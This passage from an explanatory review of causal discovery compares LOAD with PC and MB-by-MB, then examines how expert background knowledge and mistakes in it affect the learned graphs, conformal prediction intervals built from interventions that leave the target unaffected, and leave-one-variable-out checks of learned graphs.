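If the second step fails, LOAD returns the possible parent sets of X, and the analyst can report a range of effects as above.

The table compares LOAD with PC and with MB-by-MB, a local method that adjusts for the parents of the cause. It shows what Schubert and colleagues call the intervention distance, which is the absolute error in the estimated effect, averaged over both directions between the pair. Each range covers the graph sizes tested, from 100 to 1,000 variables in every row except the kernel test. Variables had two neighbours on average.

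| Independence tests | Samples for learning | PC | MB-by-MB | LOAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | – | 0.003–0.004 | 0.019–0.032 | 0.003–0.004 |
| Linear Gaussian data, Fisher test | 10,000 | 0.038–0.152 | 0.067–0.120 | 0.003–0.010 |
| Linear Gaussian data, kernel test | 1,000 | 0.35–0.51 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.13–0.28 |
| Binary data | 10,000 | 0.016–0.022 | 0.022–0.038 | 0.021–0.039 |

With perfect tests, PC and LOAD are equally accurate, so LOAD's advantage on linear data comes from making fewer damaging test errors. With 1,000 variables, LOAD ran about 11,000 Fisher tests, while PC ran about 555,000. On binary data, however, PC had lower error at every graph size. To find the variables that together carry all the information about a target, LOAD needs large conditioning sets, and tests on binary data lose power quickly as those sets grow.

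With 500 linear Gaussian samples and 200 variables, LOAD had between one and two wrong variables in the average neighbourhood (the paper's main text and appendix give different figures), when the true neighbourhood has only about two variables. Its adjustment sets and effect estimates were still better than those of most competing methods, and it almost never classified an effect as identifiable when it wasn't.

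An analyst with only 500 samples in total should expect worse results than these. To avoid the bias from reusing data, Schubert and colleagues estimated every effect from 10,000 fresh samples, so the errors reflect the quality of the adjustment set and include very little estimation noise. They also dropped the best five and worst five of each method's 100 runs, which hides rare large failures.

### Background knowledge, and mistakes in it

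Experts can often say that two variables are directly linked, which way an arrow points, or that no direct link exists. Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* that even correct knowledge can introduce errors if the software mishandles it. Suppose the true graph is the chain X → Y → Z and the expert correctly says that X and Z have no direct link. Two popular implementations of PC then delete that edge without running a test and record an empty separating set. This leads to the false collider X → Y ← Z, the same error that small samples caused in the weak chain, but here it occurs even with unlimited data.

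Their version of PC still searches for a separating set for each pair of variables whose edge the expert has ruled out, but does so at the end, when fewer candidate sets remain. More expert knowledge made its graphs more accurate, whereas it made those from existing implementations less accurate in most settings. Knowing the directions of arrows improved effect estimates most. Using knowledge during the search instead of afterwards mainly saved computing time and left the accuracy of the estimates about the same.

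They then added errors to the knowledge in systems with 100 variables. They made 10% of the statements wrong for pairs with a true edge and 5% wrong for pairs without one. The lower rate can still produce more errors, because far more pairs have no edge. With three neighbours per variable, such a graph has about 150 edges and 4,800 pairs without an edge, so an expert who commented on every pair would get about 15 true edges wrong and assert about 240 edges that don't exist.

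The algorithms differed most sharply in running time. SNAP(∞), which speeds up its search by discarding variables that can't be causes of the targets, became prohibitively slow as flawed knowledge increased. The local methods, including LOAD, ran faster with more knowledge despite the errors in it, as did PC with perfect independence tests. Errors in the estimated effects generally rose with the amount of flawed knowledge, because at a constant error rate, more knowledge includes more wrong arrows. These errors stayed fairly low overall, and the local methods were again the most robust. Given the same mistakes in the knowledge, the algorithms' effect estimates differed in accuracy, even with perfect independence tests.

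An analyst should therefore prefer a few reliable statements to a complete list that is partly guesswork. The order of events is a good place to start because it rules out many arrows and is rarely wrong.

### Prediction intervals from unaffected interventions

In experiments that perturb one gene at a time, an analyst may want to predict a gene's activity under an untried perturbation. In *Partial Causal Structure Learning for Valid Selective Conformal Inference under Interventions*, Asiaee, Aryan and Long (2026) do this using information about which interventions leave the target unaffected, a much simpler piece of causal structure than a graph.

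Their intervals come from conformal prediction, which works with any predictor. The analyst sets aside some interventions and measures the predictor's absolute error on each. With m errors and an allowed miss rate of α, the half-width of the interval is the kth smallest error, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If the new error is equally likely to take any rank among these errors, the interval covers the outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

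This ranking argument can fail if some interventions affect the target and the new one doesn't. Suppose 5 of 50 interventions affect the target and produce the five largest errors. A 90% interval from all 50 uses the 46th smallest error, which comes from one of those five. An interval from the other 45 interventions uses their 42nd smallest error and is shorter.

The method finds the unaffected cases by testing which variables change under each intervention. It then removes false positives using the rule that if intervening on B changes A, it should also change everything A affects. Mistakenly discarding an intervention that doesn't affect the target leaves fewer errors to rank, while mistakenly including one that does can lower coverage.

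If the analyst selects s interventions and only m of them leave the target unaffected, the main theorem of Asiaee and colleagues guarantees a coverage of at least

1 − α − (s − m)/(m + 1)

The proof establishes a much stronger lower bound on coverage than the theorem states, 1 − α(s + 1)/(m + 1). With α = 0.1, 120 selected interventions and 30% contamination, the theorem guarantees only 48% coverage, but the stronger bound guarantees 86%. In simulations designed to make contamination shorten the intervals, coverage fell from 90.5% without contamination to 86.7% at 30%, close to the stronger bound. In practice, an intervention that changes the target will often produce larger errors, which lengthen the intervals and raise coverage.

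The difference between the bounds matters for correcting the intervals. Asiaee and colleagues subtract the theorem's coverage loss from α, which leaves nothing with 120 interventions and 10% contamination, so the corrected interval is infinite. Under the stronger bound, a 93% interval would guarantee 90% coverage even at 30% contamination. Either correction requires the analyst to know an upper limit on the contamination, whereas the experiments used the actual level.

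On real data, selecting interventions did not improve the prediction intervals. Asiaee and colleagues used 50 gene perturbations in a human cell line, about 40 of them for calibration, and predicted the activity of about 5,000 genes. Intervals calibrated on the selected interventions had the same coverage (88.8%) and average width as intervals calibrated on all of them. Most perturbations don't affect a given gene, so the method kept nearly all of them. The corrected intervals had 90.6% coverage, but only 60% of them were finite. The method also applies only if the new perturbation doesn't affect the target gene, which the analyst has to judge before seeing the result.

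### Checking a graph without knowing the true one

Leave-one-variable-out prediction tests a discovery algorithm on data when the true graph is unknown. The analyst picks two variables and runs the algorithm twice, omitting one variable in the first run and the other in the second. Together, the two learned graphs often imply how the omitted variables should be related, although neither run included both. The analyst then compares this prediction with the full data.

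Take the chain X → Y → Z with all coefficients and noise variances equal to 1, and suppose the noise is non-Gaussian, so that an algorithm can orient a single edge. The run without Z returns X → Y, and the run without X returns Y → Z. The second result also claims that Y and Z have no hidden common cause. If X affected Z directly as well as through Y, X would be one, so X must affect Z only through Y. The covariance of X and Z should then be

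cov(X, Y) · cov(Y, Z) / var(Y) = 1 × 2 / 2 = 1

The resulting prediction of Z is X, with a mean squared error of 2. If the second run had wrongly returned Z → Y, X and Z would be independent causes of Y, and the best prediction of Z from X would be the mean of Z, with an error of 3. But X does predict Z in the full data, so the analyst would know that at least one run was wrong.

Passing the check is weaker evidence. If the first run had returned Y → X and the second Y → Z, the predicted covariance would still be 1, because the fork and the chain are Markov equivalent. The graph would pass but be wrong about every effect of X. The check also loses power in small samples. In the earlier chain with weak links, it would need about 970 samples to reliably tell the chain from the collider, as many as PC needs to avoid the false collider.
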